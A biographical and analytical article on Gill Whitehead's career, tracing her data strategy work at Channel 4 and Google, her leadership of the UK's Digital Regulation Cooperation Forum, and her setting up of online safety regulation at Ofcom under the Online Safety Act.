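# Gill Whitehead: from data executive at Channel 4 and Google to head of online safety at Ofcom

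## Data and strategy work at Channel 4 and Google

Gill Whitehead is a British executive who held senior posts at the broadcaster Channel 4 from 2008 to 2016 and at Google from 2016 to 2020 before moving into regulation. In November 2021 she became the first chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the voluntary body through which four UK regulators coordinate their digital work. From April 2023 to September 2024 she ran the Online Safety Group at Ofcom, the UK regulator for broadcasting, telecoms, post and, since 2023, online safety. Channel 4, which launched in 1982, is publicly owned and has a public service remit, but it gets most of its income from advertising and relies on independent producers for its programmes.

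### From the Bank of England to television

Whitehead began her career as an economist at the Bank of England but did not take to the culture. Faull's *Girl Guides*, a March 2014 profile in the trade magazine The Drum, quotes her recalling "grey haired white men wearing bow ties". She left for strategy consulting, at Andersen and Deloitte, and moved into television through a client, the Swedish cable company Com Hem, which she helped launch what she believes was the first digital television service. BBC Worldwide, then the BBC's commercial arm, hired her at 28 as head of strategy, with a seat on its executive committee.

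She then looked to move from strategy into running a business. According to Daily Research News Online's *Channel 4 Names Audience Tech & Insight Lead* (2011), where she appears as Gill Pritchard, she became BBC Worldwide's director of children's and led its commercial on-demand strategy. The on-demand work included heading a commercial version of the iPlayer, the BBC's catch-up service. In The Drum, she advised making that kind of move within one's current company, because the support is there.

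Whitehead joined Channel 4 as director of strategy in September 2008. In August 2010 she also took on corporate development, which covered acquisitions and partnerships.

### The viewer engagement strategy

In January 2011 Channel 4 promoted her to a new post, director of audience technologies and insight. She had to combine the existing research team, the viewer support team and audience technologies into one group, and was responsible for everything from collecting data to using it commercially. Research Live's *Channel 4 creates board-level research and insight role* reported that David Abraham, the chief executive, called the job a first for UK broadcasting. Whitehead told Faull that televisions were now online, and that Abraham wanted her to use that connection to find out more about who was watching and to tailor what Channel 4 offered them.

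A conventional broadcaster estimates its audience from a sample of households and doesn't know who any particular viewer is, whereas an internet service can know if the viewer signs in. In Figaro Digital's *In-depth* (2013), an interview, Whitehead gave two reasons for wanting Channel 4 to know its viewers. The interview, sometimes dated 2014, is from 2 July 2013, which fits her remark that the strategy had begun two years earlier. Her first reason was that the public owns Channel 4, and she wanted the broadcaster to be closer to its owners. The second was that Channel 4 had to fund itself. Ofcom's *Review of Channel 4 Corporation’s delivery of its media content duties* (2014) found that the main channel's share of viewing had fallen from 9.4% to 4.9% in the ten years to 2013.

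The board approved the spending in 2011. Channel 4 announced a "multi-million pound investment" in its own viewer database, along with specialist posts. Sanjeevan Bala, formerly of the customer-data company Dunnhumby, joined to oversee the database and set the rules for how Channel 4 captured, stored and used data. Steve Forde, until then head of digital marketing, took charge of relations with viewers. Sue Gray moved up to lead research on new forms of advertising. Whitehead told Faull that the whole team took two years to assemble because "talent in this area is so hard to find", and she gave the team most of the credit. She said it was harder to persuade colleagues in a traditional media company to go along with the change.

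Channel 4 got the data by asking users of 4oD, its on-demand service, to register, starting in 2011. It asked for their name, email, date of birth, gender and full postal address, and in return offered benefits such as exclusive material, online premieres and access to private screenings. Whitehead told Figaro Digital that the choice to rely on first-party data, which an organisation collects directly from its own users, set Channel 4 apart.

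It also meant that Whitehead had to address privacy, which she did with the "viewer promise", a public commitment presented by the comedian Alan Carr. The Knowledge's *Channel 4 Makes Data Promise* listed three commitments: Channel 4 would never sell personal data to third parties, would not send unwanted email, and would delete the details of anyone who asked. The article gives the number of registered viewers as more than 2 million, which suggests it was published no later than the second half of 2011. The first commitment ruled out selling the records, but Channel 4 could still use them to target advertisements and charge advertisers for the service. Whitehead said in 2013 that Channel 4 told people it wanted their postal address for targeted advertising, and that 75% of them still gave it.

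She called that "a very clear value exchange". The figure partly supports her, since people gave their home address when they could see what it was for. But it covers only people who were already registering, so it doesn't show how other viewers saw the exchange.

### How Channel 4 used the data

Whitehead named four uses to Figaro Digital: making viewers more aware of programmes, marketing, insight into the audience, and advertising.

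Programme awareness could be quite simple. When someone complained on Twitter that a series had ended, Channel 4 recorded this and told that person when the series came back six months later. Whitehead described this as "really good customer services". Advanced Television's *C4 viewer database hits 10m unique users* (2014) describes more complex methods. A "Watch Next" feature on 4oD used an algorithm to pick a suggestion at the end of each programme, and Channel 4 sent emails with recommendations that drew on what the person had already watched. These suggestions led to a viewing more than twice as often for registered viewers as for others. Registered viewers were probably keener to begin with, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the algorithm.

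Channel 4 chose which trailers to show each person on 4oD based on what they had watched. Whitehead's team also tried to predict which shows would get people talking online, and concentrated marketing spending on those. Its analysts used open-source software and cloud services, much of it from Silicon Valley companies, to process billions of viewer interactions cheaply.

Advertising brought in the money, and a broadcaster that knows who is watching can show each group a different advertisement. Whitehead's example for Figaro Digital was a sports utility vehicle, which appeals both to people who want to throw a surfboard in the back and to people who need to move a family around. Channel 4 tested a more modest version in the first half of 2013. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Channel 4 Hits 10m Registered Users, Following 4OD Targeted Ad Launch* (2014), seven large brands, including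 Unilever, Nokia and McDonald's, aimed 4oD advertisements at groups that advertisers already buy on television, such as 16- to 34-year-olds. In a follow-up study, the research firms comScore and MTM London found that viewers clicked on the targeted advertisements 109% more often than on those in a standard 4oD campaign. Channel 4 put the product on general sale at the start of 2014.

Its partners in the study also reported that ad recognition rose by 67%. These are relative gains, and the published accounts leave out the starting rates. If the click rate was very low to begin with, it would still be low after doubling. The study was also part of a sales launch. It is decent evidence that targeting worked better than no targeting on 4oD, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how much that was worth to an advertiser.

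### What the figures support

Channel 4 announced on 4 February 2014 that it had more than 10 million registered viewers, including half of the UK's 16- to 24-year-olds. It had passed that mark during 2013, two years ahead of its target. Channel 4's *Historical metrics 2010–2014* allows a comparison with the rest of the business.

| Year | Registered viewers (millions) | On-demand views (millions) | Advertising and sponsorship revenue (£ millions) |
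|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.5 | 372 | 848 |
| 2011 | 3.2 | 429 | 845 |
| 2012 | 6.3 | 450 | 844 |
| 2013 | 10.2 | 476 | 846 |
| 2014 | 11.3 | 587 | 869 |

These are all the broadcaster's own figures. Ofcom took the registration count in its review from Channel 4's annual statement. The count is at least fairly strict, since it excludes duplicates and anyone inactive for two years. Whitehead later told a conference in Sydney that the total had passed 12 million, according to B&T's *Disruption Can Be TV’s Saviour says UK Boss*. The article is undated but, judging by the total, probably dates from 2015 or early 2016.

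Only 29.5% of 4oD views in 2013, about 140 million of 476 million, came from logged-in viewers. Channel 4 could not link the rest to registered people, and Ofcom noted that the broadcaster was working to raise the logged-in share for this reason.

Whitehead said in 2013 that the reminders and recommendations were increasing viewing. They may have contributed to the 28% rise in on-demand views between 2010 and 2013, but Channel 4 also increased the number of platforms and devices offering its services from six to 19 over the same years, which alone could explain a rise of that size.

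In the February 2014 announcement, Whitehead said that the data investment was "now in profit this year", and a month later she told Faull that she was proud of "bringing the whole thing into profit within three years of starting". She did not say what she counted as costs or how she decided which revenue to attribute to the data. The closest published figure is for all revenue from outside scheduled broadcasting, which Channel 4 reported grew by 15% in 2013 to £61 million. That was about 7% of the corporation's income, and a good deal of it had nothing to do with the database. Total advertising revenue barely changed until 2014. Whitehead's claim is plausible, because a few million pounds of extra advertising could have covered an investment of this kind, but her own statements are the only evidence for it. The figures also don't show that the database had changed Channel 4's finances as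 a whole by the end of 2013.

### Data, editors and technology firms

Television people worried that a broadcaster guided by viewing data would end up making only what the data favoured. Whitehead replied that data should help a programme find its audience. She said in the 2014 announcement that big data "can support creativity" because advertisers pay more for targeted slots, which funds programmes, and recommendations connect those programmes to the people likely to enjoy them. In Sydney she spoke of "respectfully steering individuals to programs that they will love", and said that personalisation would never change the power of a great programme to move an audience. She also wanted recommendations to leave room for serendipity. Channel 4 was by then reworking its recommendation system to sometimes surprise people and to promote new creative voices, in keeping with its public remit.

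On this view editors decide what to make and the data team helps people find it, but Channel 4 said in the same announcement that the next phase of the strategy would use viewing data to inform the teams who commission programmes. Whitehead told Faull that she would take the team's techniques to the creative side of the business, and B&T's account of her Sydney talk lists research into potential new shows among the uses of the data. She was not proposing that an algorithm choose programmes, but using data to inform commissioning goes further than using it to steer viewers to finished shows. She did not say in these statements how much weight the data should carry when an editor disagreed with it.

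She was blunter about technology companies that told broadcasters how to do their jobs. Success in consumer electronics, she said in Sydney, did not make them experts in television, any more than it made them "experts in sofas because viewers sit on them while watching TV". Her irritation was partly practical. About two years earlier, she had complained to Figaro Digital that every device needed its own configuration of Channel 4's programmes, which raised distribution costs just as online revenue was growing. She had also sat on the board of YouView, an internet-connected television joint venture. Her own database ran on Silicon Valley's tools, and she told the Sydney audience to embrace disruption, so she objected to the lecturing and the cost rather than to the technology itself.

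### Google and Oxford

In 2016 Whitehead joined Google as senior director of market insight for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Research Live's *Channel 4’s Whitehead joins Google*. Abraham credited her with "creating an industry leading model for viewer engagement". She later became senior director of client solutions and analytics at Google UK. Ofcom's *Gill Whitehead appointed Chief Executive of Digital Regulators Forum* (2021) states that she led specialist teams in data science, analytics, measurement and user experience there and belonged to the UK management group. Both Google jobs were in advertising and research, and neither description mentions responsibility for content moderation or for Google's dealings with regulators.

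Whitehead published little during these years. The main piece is her signed introduction to Google's *Effectiveness Now* (2018), a booklet for advertisers. She wrote that companies in the same industry differed more in their use of data than industries differed from each other, and she took this as a sign that marketing leadership mattered. She also wrote that companies running controlled experiments on their marketing, which compare a group that sees an advertisement with a similar group that does not, were finding that their usual ways of deciding what to spend were "sub-optimal".

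Whitehead based the first point on a Boston Consulting Group study of 40 companies in four European countries, which Google had commissioned. The most advanced companies attributed 18% in extra revenue to data-driven marketing, and the least advanced 1.7%. The companies reported these figures themselves, and Google sells advertising. Whitehead was open about Google's interest, saying "when our clients succeed and grow, so do we." Her case for experiments is stronger, because an experiment can show that an advertisement had no effect. She also gave a talk for Google with a colleague, Virginia Falcon, at the 2019 Women in Data event, called "Finding your purpose, Finding your Voice".

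Whitehead left Google in 2020 after four years, according to ITPro's *Former Google director Gill Whitehead appointed CEO of UK digital regulator forum*. Capacity Media's *UK appoints former Google exec as first online regulator* also says she was there until 2020. Informa, the events and publishing group where she was a non-executive director, already described the Google job in the past tense in its annual report for 2020. The report says she spent three years in the UK role, which leaves about one for the regional role before it. When the DRCF appointed her in November 2021, Michael Veale, an associate professor of digital rights and regulation at University College London, wrongly wrote on Twitter that she had "quite literally been working for Google for the last 5 years". The Stack's *Former Google executive appointed to lead new UK Digital Regulators Forum* quoted his remark.

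She had therefore left Google at least ten months, and perhaps nearly two years, before the forum announced her appointment. Veale's arithmetic was wrong, but correcting it does little to weaken his underlying objection to a recent Google executive coordinating the regulators that oversee Google.

Whitehead returned to university while still at Google, to study for a master's degree in the social sciences of the internet at the Oxford Internet Institute from October 2019 to August 2021. The institute's profile, *Gill Whitehead*, describes the degree as preparation for her regulatory posts. That may be partly hindsight, as she enrolled nine months before the DRCF existed. She researched data sharing between the public and private sectors, but the profile lists no thesis.

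## Coordinating four digital regulators, 2021 to 2023

Several bodies regulate online services in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers competition and consumer protection, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers financial services, and Ofcom covers communications and some kinds of online content. One service can fall under all four. When fraudsters advertise a fake investment on a social network, the scam concerns the FCA, the platform concerns Ofcom, and the ICO may ask how the network used personal data to target the advertisement.

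The rules can also conflict, as they did over Google's "Privacy Sandbox", a case described in the DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022). In August 2019 Google announced plans to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. These small files let advertising companies follow a person from one website to another, so removing them could improve privacy. But rival advertising companies relied on them, and Google, which sells advertising itself, would design the replacement. A regulator concerned only with privacy might have welcomed a plan that one concerned only with competition might have tried to stop.

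The CMA and the ICO worked on the case together. The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, and in May the two regulators published a joint statement on how competition law and data protection law fit together. In November the ICO set out what it expected of any replacement for cookies. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google, which gave both regulators a continuing role in overseeing the new tools. The DRCF presents this as proof that cooperation works, and it is a good example, although the commitments were binding because of the CMA's own legal powers, and the two regulators' talks had grown out of an earlier CMA study of online advertising.

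### A forum without powers

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the DRCF in July 2020, and the FCA joined as a full member in April 2021. It was a voluntary arrangement staffed entirely by its members' employees. Stephen Almond, a director at the ICO, told a parliamentary inquiry that, as a result, "there is no process whereby we can overrule one regulator within the grouping" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Digital regulation*, 2021).

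The forum's chief executive ran a secretariat drawn from the four regulators and worked with their chief executives, including Melanie Dawes of Ofcom, who chaired the forum. The post involved coordinating the regulators but carried no power to command them. The charity Carnegie UK argued in its evidence to the *Lords Communications and Digital Committee enquiry into Digital Regulation* that cooperation would depend largely on the personalities and incentives of senior managers, and that a "lone wolf" at one regulator would make the others less effective.

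### The appointment and the Google objection

The DRCF announced Whitehead's appointment on 1 November 2021, and she started on 15 November. The regulators chose her themselves, although The Stack reported that the government had appointed her. In Ofcom's announcement, Dawes called her expertise "invaluable", and Andrea Coscelli, chief executive of the CMA, said her experience made her "ideally suited" to the job. This praise is weak evidence because it came from the people who had just hired her, but the regulators did need people with her expertise. Officials from all four regulators appeared before the Lords committee the day after the announcement, according to its *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). The regulators' witnesses told the inquiry that they struggled to recruit specialists because they could not match the salaries at large technology companies.

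Michael Veale, the University College London academic who got her leaving date wrong, called the appointment "astounding", whatever her personal grasp of the issues, and predicted "jubilation over at Google Public Policy". The Stack published his remarks alongside a list of Google's legal troubles, including CMA investigations, a European Commission inquiry into its advertising technology, and European fines of €4.34 billion and €2.42 billion that Google was contesting. Only the CMA investigations concerned the forum. The CMA's Privacy Sandbox investigation was still open when she arrived, and it concerned advertising, the side of Google she had worked on.

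Whitehead had left Google the year before and had no say in the CMA's decisions on the company, so she could not decide a case in its favour. She could still have had some influence, because a coordinator helps to choose which problems regulators tackle together and whom they listen to. The announcement did not mention any arrangement for keeping her out of matters involving Google.

Parliament had no chance to ask about this beforehand. On 16 November, her second day in the job, Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, suggested to the Lords committee that Parliament should have had that chance, according to the committee's transcript. In *Digital Regulation* (2022), a Lords debate on the committee's report the following summer, committee member Lord Vaizey treated her background as a point in her favour, describing her as "a well-respected chief executive who comes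 from industry".

### Coherence, collaboration and capability

Whitehead summed up the job as "3 C's" in *Bringing together regulatory thinking in the digital space*, a March 2022 post on the CMA's blog. Coherence meant working out how the regulators' rules fit together, so that companies and consumers knew where they stood. Collaboration meant joint projects on the hardest problems, and capability meant building and sharing skills. The forum's 2021–22 plan, which predated her, already had three similar priorities, so her contribution was mostly to state them more clearly.

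The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2022 to 2023* (2022) turned the three aims into projects. The ICO had a code protecting children's data and Ofcom regulated video-sharing platforms such as TikTok, so the two planned a joint framework for supervising services covered by both regimes. They would test it in workshops using made-up scenarios, and publish research on what parents and children thought of age checks. The CMA and the ICO would monitor Google's commitments and examine Apple's restrictions on tracking. Ofcom and the FCA would continue their work on online scams, and all four regulators would look for ways to recruit and keep specialists.

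In her foreword, Whitehead defined success as each regulator becoming more effective because they worked together. The aim is sensible but hard to test, since nobody can observe how the four would have done separately.

In March 2022 the forum launched a public research portal, one of its first products, with more than 80 pieces of recent research from its four members and from the Bank of England, the Intellectual Property Office, the Advertising Standards Authority and the Gambling Commission. Whitehead reasoned that the forum could not see where it would add anything until it knew what others had already done.

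The portal only collected existing work, which may have been the right choice. Murray had told the Lords committee that reports on digital regulation were coming out almost daily and that he could not keep up with them, a problem that a portal helps with. It does not address Carnegie UK's complaint to the same inquiry that all this study of future technology had produced little regulation.

### The algorithm papers

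On 28 April 2022 the DRCF published two discussion papers on algorithms, a term it used for any automated system that processes data, from simple statistical models to machine learning. The regulators had held more than 20 events with academics, companies and officials over the previous year, and much of the work therefore began before Whitehead arrived. They labelled both papers as material for debate, not policy.

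Stefan Hunt of the CMA spoke for the project team. Whitehead commented more generally in the press release, which Finextra carried as *UK’s digital watchdogs take a closer look at algorithms*. She said algorithms were "busy but hidden in the background of our digital lives", and that firms sometimes misused them because they did not understand them well enough.

The first paper, the DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), set out six concerns the regulators shared: transparency, fairness, access to information and services, resilience, people's ability to make informed choices, and competition. The regulators found that organisations buying or using algorithms often knew little about their origins or limits, and that algorithms could cause harm no one intended.

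One of the regulators' examples was an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Costs were lower on average for black patients than for white patients with the same chronic conditions, so the algorithm was less likely to refer black patients to specialist programmes. The regulators also warned that deleting ethnicity from the data may not prevent discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for it. They did not consider human oversight a foolproof safeguard either, partly because people tend to trust a machine's output. They added that their understanding of the risks was limited.

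The second paper, the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), dealt with how to check these systems. It distinguished three kinds of audit:

- A governance audit examines whether an organisation followed the right procedures, for instance by reviewing its impact assessments.
- An empirical audit measures an algorithm's effects from its inputs and outputs. The Wall Street Journal did something like this in 2021, when it had 100 bots watch TikTok videos to find out what the app would recommend.
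- A technical audit looks inside the system, at its code, data or method.

The regulators found that, outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation, few specific rules governed such audits and no one vetted those who sold them. Without agreed standards, they wrote, an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Academics and non-profit organisations struggled to access systems, and risked legal penalties if they collected data from websites automatically. Even when an audit found a problem, the people affected often had no way to get redress. The regulators suggested that they could issue guidance, help to develop standards, accredit auditors or secure them access, if the benefits justified the cost to firms.

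The DRCF reported that most respondents supported the papers, though some wanted more attention to workers and the environment. The papers clearly describe what was wrong with auditing but offer only possible remedies. In its 2022–23 plan, the DRCF promised research on the market for outside auditors. In September 2023, the regulators were still describing future work on that market in *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems*.

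### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The Lords committee published its report on 13 December 2021, four weeks after Whitehead started, so its criticisms concerned the forum's design rather than her performance. The committee called the DRCF "a small step in the right direction". Its most serious concern was that nobody could settle disputes between members. Strong encryption, for example, protects privacy but can make it harder to protect children, and a company might use such a conflict to play one regulator off against another. The committee also thought the membership too narrow. Murray had pointed out that the forum was working on children's issues without the Children's Commissioner as a member. Finally, Parliament could hold each regulator to account but not the forum itself.

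The committee wanted a law to turn the DRCF into a "Digital Regulation Board" with the power to direct its members and an independent chair answerable to Parliament. It also wanted more regulators to join and a joint committee of both Houses to oversee digital regulation.

The forum had told the inquiry that a new overarching authority would create more coordination work and compete for scarce staff. Kate Davies of Ofcom added that expanding too quickly would make it harder to get things done. However, according to a July 2022 House of Lords Library briefing, the three founders had acknowledged the "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" in 2021 and suggested legal duties to consult and cooperate. They and the committee therefore agreed that some legislation would help, but differed over whether anyone should be able to give the regulators orders.

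The government sided with the regulators on that question. In March 2022 it rejected the board, arguing that such a body would make it unclear who was accountable for what, and that ministers and Parliament should settle trade-offs between regulators. It rejected the joint committee because it might duplicate the work of existing committees. In the July debate (*Digital Regulation*, 2022), the minister, Lord Parkinson, added that a voluntary forum could move faster than a statutory body, and that adding members would slow the forum down. The government did accept narrower measures, including duties for the ICO and the CMA's Digital Markets Unit to consult other regulators.

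The government had a good argument about accountability, because how far privacy should give way to competition is partly a political choice, and a board directing four independent regulators would blur responsibility for the result. But this argument does not help regulators who disagree about how to apply existing law. As evidence of progress, Parkinson cited the portal, the algorithm papers, the workplan and a statement on online safety and competition. The regulators could produce all of these without a serious dispute, so they reveal little about how the forum would handle one. In *Digital Regulation*, Baroness Stowell, the committee's new chair, accepted that flexibility had benefits but still thought the forum needed a legal basis to deal with conflicts.

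On 28 April 2022, Whitehead addressed accountability in *Delivering the UK pro-innovation approach to digital regulation*, a letter to Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, on behalf of all four regulators. She offered to report to Parliament on the forum's progress, in addition to each regulator's existing obligations to it, and promised to publish a memorandum on how the members reached collective decisions. She did not ask for new powers. The workplan published that day said the committee had recognised the DRCF as "a step in the right direction", but omitted the committee's word "small".

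In October 2022 she reviewed the forum's progress in *Responses to uncertainty* (2022), a post for members of techUK, the technology trade association. She called the DRCF "something of a start-up" and asked whether it had the right priorities, whether its joint work was effective, and whether it did enough for innovation and growth. She did not return to the committee's questions about powers and accountability. She was pleased with progress but wanted more work on algorithms and faster work on joint advice for companies whose products fell under more than one regulator. By May 2025 the forum had piloted such advice as a free service covering all four remits, according to the DRCF's *Speech at techUK Pro-Growth Regulation Report Launch* (2025).

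### Handover to Kate Jones

On 30 November 2022, Bloomberg's *UK Internet Watchdog Increasingly Led by Ex-Big Tech Executives* (2022) reported Whitehead's next job: Ofcom had hired her to lead its regulation of search engines and social media. Her past at Google came up again, this time as part of a pattern, because Ofcom had also recruited senior people from Amazon and Meta.

The DRCF's *Kate Jones appointed new head of Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2023) announced Whitehead's successor on 4 April 2023. Jones, who started on 2 May, had worked on international law and human rights at the Foreign Office, directed a diplomatic studies programme at Oxford and published on the governance of AI. In a speech that July, she still grouped the forum's projects under coherence, collaboration and capability. She described the DRCF, which remained a voluntary body, as the "connective tissue"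 between its members, according to the DRCF's *Kate Jones speaks at Westminster eForum Policy Conference* (2023).

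## Setting up online safety regulation at Ofcom, 2023 to 2024

On 30 November 2022 Ofcom announced that Whitehead would become its group director for online safety, reporting to Melanie Dawes. She started in April 2023, when Ofcom formed the Online Safety Group. Kevin Bakhurst, the group director for broadcasting and online content, had led the preparations until then. In the announcement, Whitehead said that being online brought risk as well as huge benefits, and that "over time we can achieve a safer life online for everyone" (Ofcom, 2022).

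### A post created before the law

Ofcom filled the post before Parliament had passed the Online Safety Bill. *Ofcom jumps the gun with chief censor appointment* (2022), published the next day on the trade site Telecoms.com, criticised the timing but objected more to the bill itself. According to City AM's *Former Google exec Gill Whitehead named Ofcom lead for online safety*, the government had just dropped the bill's provision on "legal but harmful" content. It also planned to make platforms enforce their own terms and conditions, which the Telecoms.com writer thought handed the state's power to companies and would lead to even more censorship. The writer still called Whitehead "very well qualified" and hoped she would use the powers with discretion.

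Ofcom expected the bill to become law in spring 2023, and Dawes said it was hiring specialists and planning enforcement to be ready. The bill did not become the Online Safety Act until October, so for her first six months Whitehead ran a group that could not yet use its main powers. Preparing early risked wasting money because Parliament could have changed or dropped the bill, but it did not give Ofcom any powers Parliament had not granted. The Act gave Ofcom 18 months to publish its main codes of practice, and the early work helped it publish the first drafts two weeks after the Act passed.

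### How the Online Safety Act works

The Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom estimated that about 100,000 services might fall under it. Each service must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, such as child abuse material, fraud or terrorism, and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Each service must also remove illegal material once it knows about it. Services that children are likely to use have further duties concerning content that is legal for adults, including pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

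In *The UK just laid out new rules for the internet*, an interview published by The Verge on 9 November 2023, Whitehead said the Act would for the first time "put a duty of care on tech firms" for the safety of their users.

Ofcom turns these general duties into codes of practice, which Parliament has to approve. A service that adopts the measures in a code counts as complying with the law. It may choose other measures, but it has to show they meet the same duties. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in the most serious cases it can seek to have a site blocked in the UK.

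Ofcom has no power to order a company to take down a particular post. In *Tech firms must clamp down on illegal online materials* (2023), Ofcom explained that its role was to make firms tackle the causes of harm by making their services safer. It would therefore ask whether a company had enough trained moderators, for example, and leave the company to decide about each video. This approach has practical advantages, because a regulator that ruled on individual posts would always act after the harm and could review only a tiny fraction of them. It also keeps a state body from judging what individuals say. Whitehead told The Verge that users would be able to complain to Ofcom about a site that broke the rules, but Ofcom does not settle individual complaints.

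### Recruiting from the companies Ofcom would regulate

In 2021 Dawes expected to add about 300 people to Ofcom's staff of 1,000 to handle the new law, according to Bloomberg. By January 2024 the online safety team had nearly 350 people, including senior recruits from Meta, Microsoft and Google, as PYMNTS's *UK Bolsters Online Safety Efforts by Recruiting Talent From Big Tech* reported. Ofcom planned to hire more.

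Almudena Lara was one of the first to join under Whitehead, as a policy director (Ofcom, 2023). She had led Google's global public policy work on child safety and, before that, the policy team at the children's charity NSPCC. Whitehead praised her "highly relevant expertise, passion and leadership experience". When Fadzai Madzingira joined to help supervise platforms, Whitehead told Ofcom that Madzingira's experience would be "invaluable". Such praise is routine for new appointments and is little evidence of how Whitehead ran the group.

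Former platform staff know what a company can measure and change, which is hard to learn from outside. They may also bring their old employer's idea of what is reasonable to ask of a company, so the objection to Whitehead's time at Google partly applies to the group she led. One test is whether Ofcom asked companies to do more than they already did.

### The illegal-harms consultation

Ofcom published its draft codes on illegal content on 9 November 2023. The documents came to more than 1,500 pages. Ofcom's press release credited Whitehead with leading the team but quoted Dawes.

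Preventing child grooming was a priority. In a survey of 2,031 children aged 11 to 18 for Ofcom, three in five had experienced online contact that potentially made them uncomfortable, and 16% had received naked or half-dressed photos or requests to share their own. Adults looking for victims often send friend requests in bulk, so Ofcom proposed that larger and higher-risk services should, by default, leave children out of lists of suggested friends, hide children's locations and connections from other users, and block direct messages from accounts outside a child's connections. These measures make it harder for strangers to reach children and don't require anyone to read messages.

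Ofcom also wanted these services to use hash matching, which compares images with a database of known child abuse images and so can't find new ones. Large services at higher risk of fraud would search for keywords linked to the sale of stolen card details. All services would name a senior person accountable for compliance and block accounts run by banned terrorist organisations. Services that test changes to their recommendation algorithms would have to check whether they might spread illegal content.

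Whitehead told The Verge that the proposals "represent best practice of what's out there" but that some firms were applying it "sporadically but not necessarily systematically". By her account, Ofcom was mostly asking companies in its first drafts to do reliably what the better ones already did. That could still matter a great deal across 100,000 services, but it meant less change for the large platforms, which already followed many of the practices.

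Whitehead said Ofcom was "broadly encouraged" by the response from technology firms in general, but would not say whether X, formerly Twitter, was cooperating. X was a possible exception because Ofcom's drafts would let users block one another easily, while X's owner, Elon Musk, had said he intended to remove the block feature.

Rebecca MacKinnon, vice-president for global advocacy at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Wikipedia, told The Verge that the foundation had only a handful of lawyers and was already struggling to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act. Whitehead acknowledged that the EU and UK laws were "regulatory cousins" and not "identical twins", so complying with both meant extra work. She pointed to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network (GOSRN), a group of national regulators that Ofcom had helped to set up.

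Shortly before the Act passed, Ofcom hosted the network in London, where Whitehead said that "the risks people face online don't respect national borders", according to *Online safety regulators stand shoulder to shoulder as global network expands*, from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. She chaired the network in 2024, and that May its members agreed to look for a common set of reasonable steps that services could take against particular harms. In Ofcom's *Global online safety regulators map out vision to improve international coordination*, Whitehead said this work would make regulation more coherent for users and companies. The work could reduce duplicated effort over time, but Wikimedia would still have to comply with two laws.

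### Children and violent content

On 15 March 2024 Ofcom published several studies of children's experiences online, summarised in *Encountering violent online content starts at primary school* (Ofcom, 2024). In the study of violent content, carried out by the research company Family, Kids and Youth, every child had seen some online, many before they were old enough to use the services where they saw it. Most came across it unintentionally, through large group chats, strangers' posts or recommendations. Some boys aged 10 to 14 felt pressure to find it funny. Children seldom reported it, partly because they feared that lingering on a video would bring more like it.

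Whitehead said children should not feel that seriously harmful content was "an inevitable or unavoidable part of their lives online", and that the study's findings sent "a powerful message to tech firms that now is the time to act". The study is good evidence of how violent videos reach children and why they go unreported. It does not show how common the experience is nationally, because "every child" means every child in the study.

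The draft children's codes that Ofcom published on 8 May 2024 dealt with several of these routes. They contained more than 40 measures:

- Services that allow harmful content, or are at higher risk of carrying it, would need highly effective age checks, such as matching a face to photo identification or estimating age from a face. Asking users to state their age would not be enough.
- Higher-risk services with recommendation algorithms would filter the most harmful material out of children's feeds and make other harmful material less prominent. Children could tell the algorithm what they did not want to see.
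- Children could decline invitations to group chats, block or mute other accounts and turn off comments on their posts.
- Large search engines would apply a safe-search setting that users believed to be children could not switch off.

Dawes again spoke for Ofcom in the press release. She said the measures went "way beyond current industry standards", a bigger claim than Whitehead had made for the illegal-harms drafts. The age checks support Dawes's claim, since many services had relied on users to state their own age. Their drawback is that a service can't identify its child users without checking adults as well.

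Peter Wanless, chief executive of the NSPCC, welcomed the drafts. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, said she would consider whether they met what children and Parliament had asked for. Some parents thought the drafts did not go far enough, according to Silicon Republic's *Ofcom moves to protect children from ‘toxic algorithms’* (2024). In a letter to parliamentarians that October, Dawes (2024) accepted that Ofcom had more to do on minimum age limits and how risks differ between age groups.

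### Too weak or too broad

The Online Safety Act Network, which represents more than 60 civil society organisations and campaigners, criticised the illegal-harms drafts at length. Ofcom had described the drafts as first versions that it would strengthen as it gathered evidence. The network's *Response to Ofcom Illegal Harms Consultation* notes that Ofcom's powers to demand information from companies only took effect on 10 January 2024, two months after the consultation opened. The network said that measures depending on such evidence would therefore have to wait for later codes, which would "take time".

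Dawes largely conceded the point about evidence in her October letter. She wrote that the timetable had prevented Ofcom from using its information powers for the first codes, which were therefore limited by published data and research. She argued that "speed and comprehensiveness are difficult to achieve together", and said Ofcom would propose further measures in spring 2025. Parliament had set the deadline, which fairly explains why the evidence was thin, but Ofcom still had to decide for itself how much evidence it needed before proposing a measure.

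Another worry was that codes aimed at large platforms would miss small sites devoted to the worst material. Dawes replied that the strongest child protections would also apply to high-risk small services. The November 2023 draft codes did this for grooming by requiring high-risk services of any size to change their default settings, but they reserved some measures, such as the keyword searches for stolen card details, for large services.

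In *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, Lorna Woods, a professor at the University of Essex, examined the draft guidance on how a company should decide whether content is illegal. She objected that it relied on a criminal standard of proof when the regime is regulatory and should use the civil one. English criminal courts must be sure that someone committed an offence, whereas civil courts ask what is more likely than not. A company applying the criminal standard would classify less content as illegal and leave more content up. Woods also questioned whether the guidance fitted "safety by design", which means building a service so that harm is less likely to arise.

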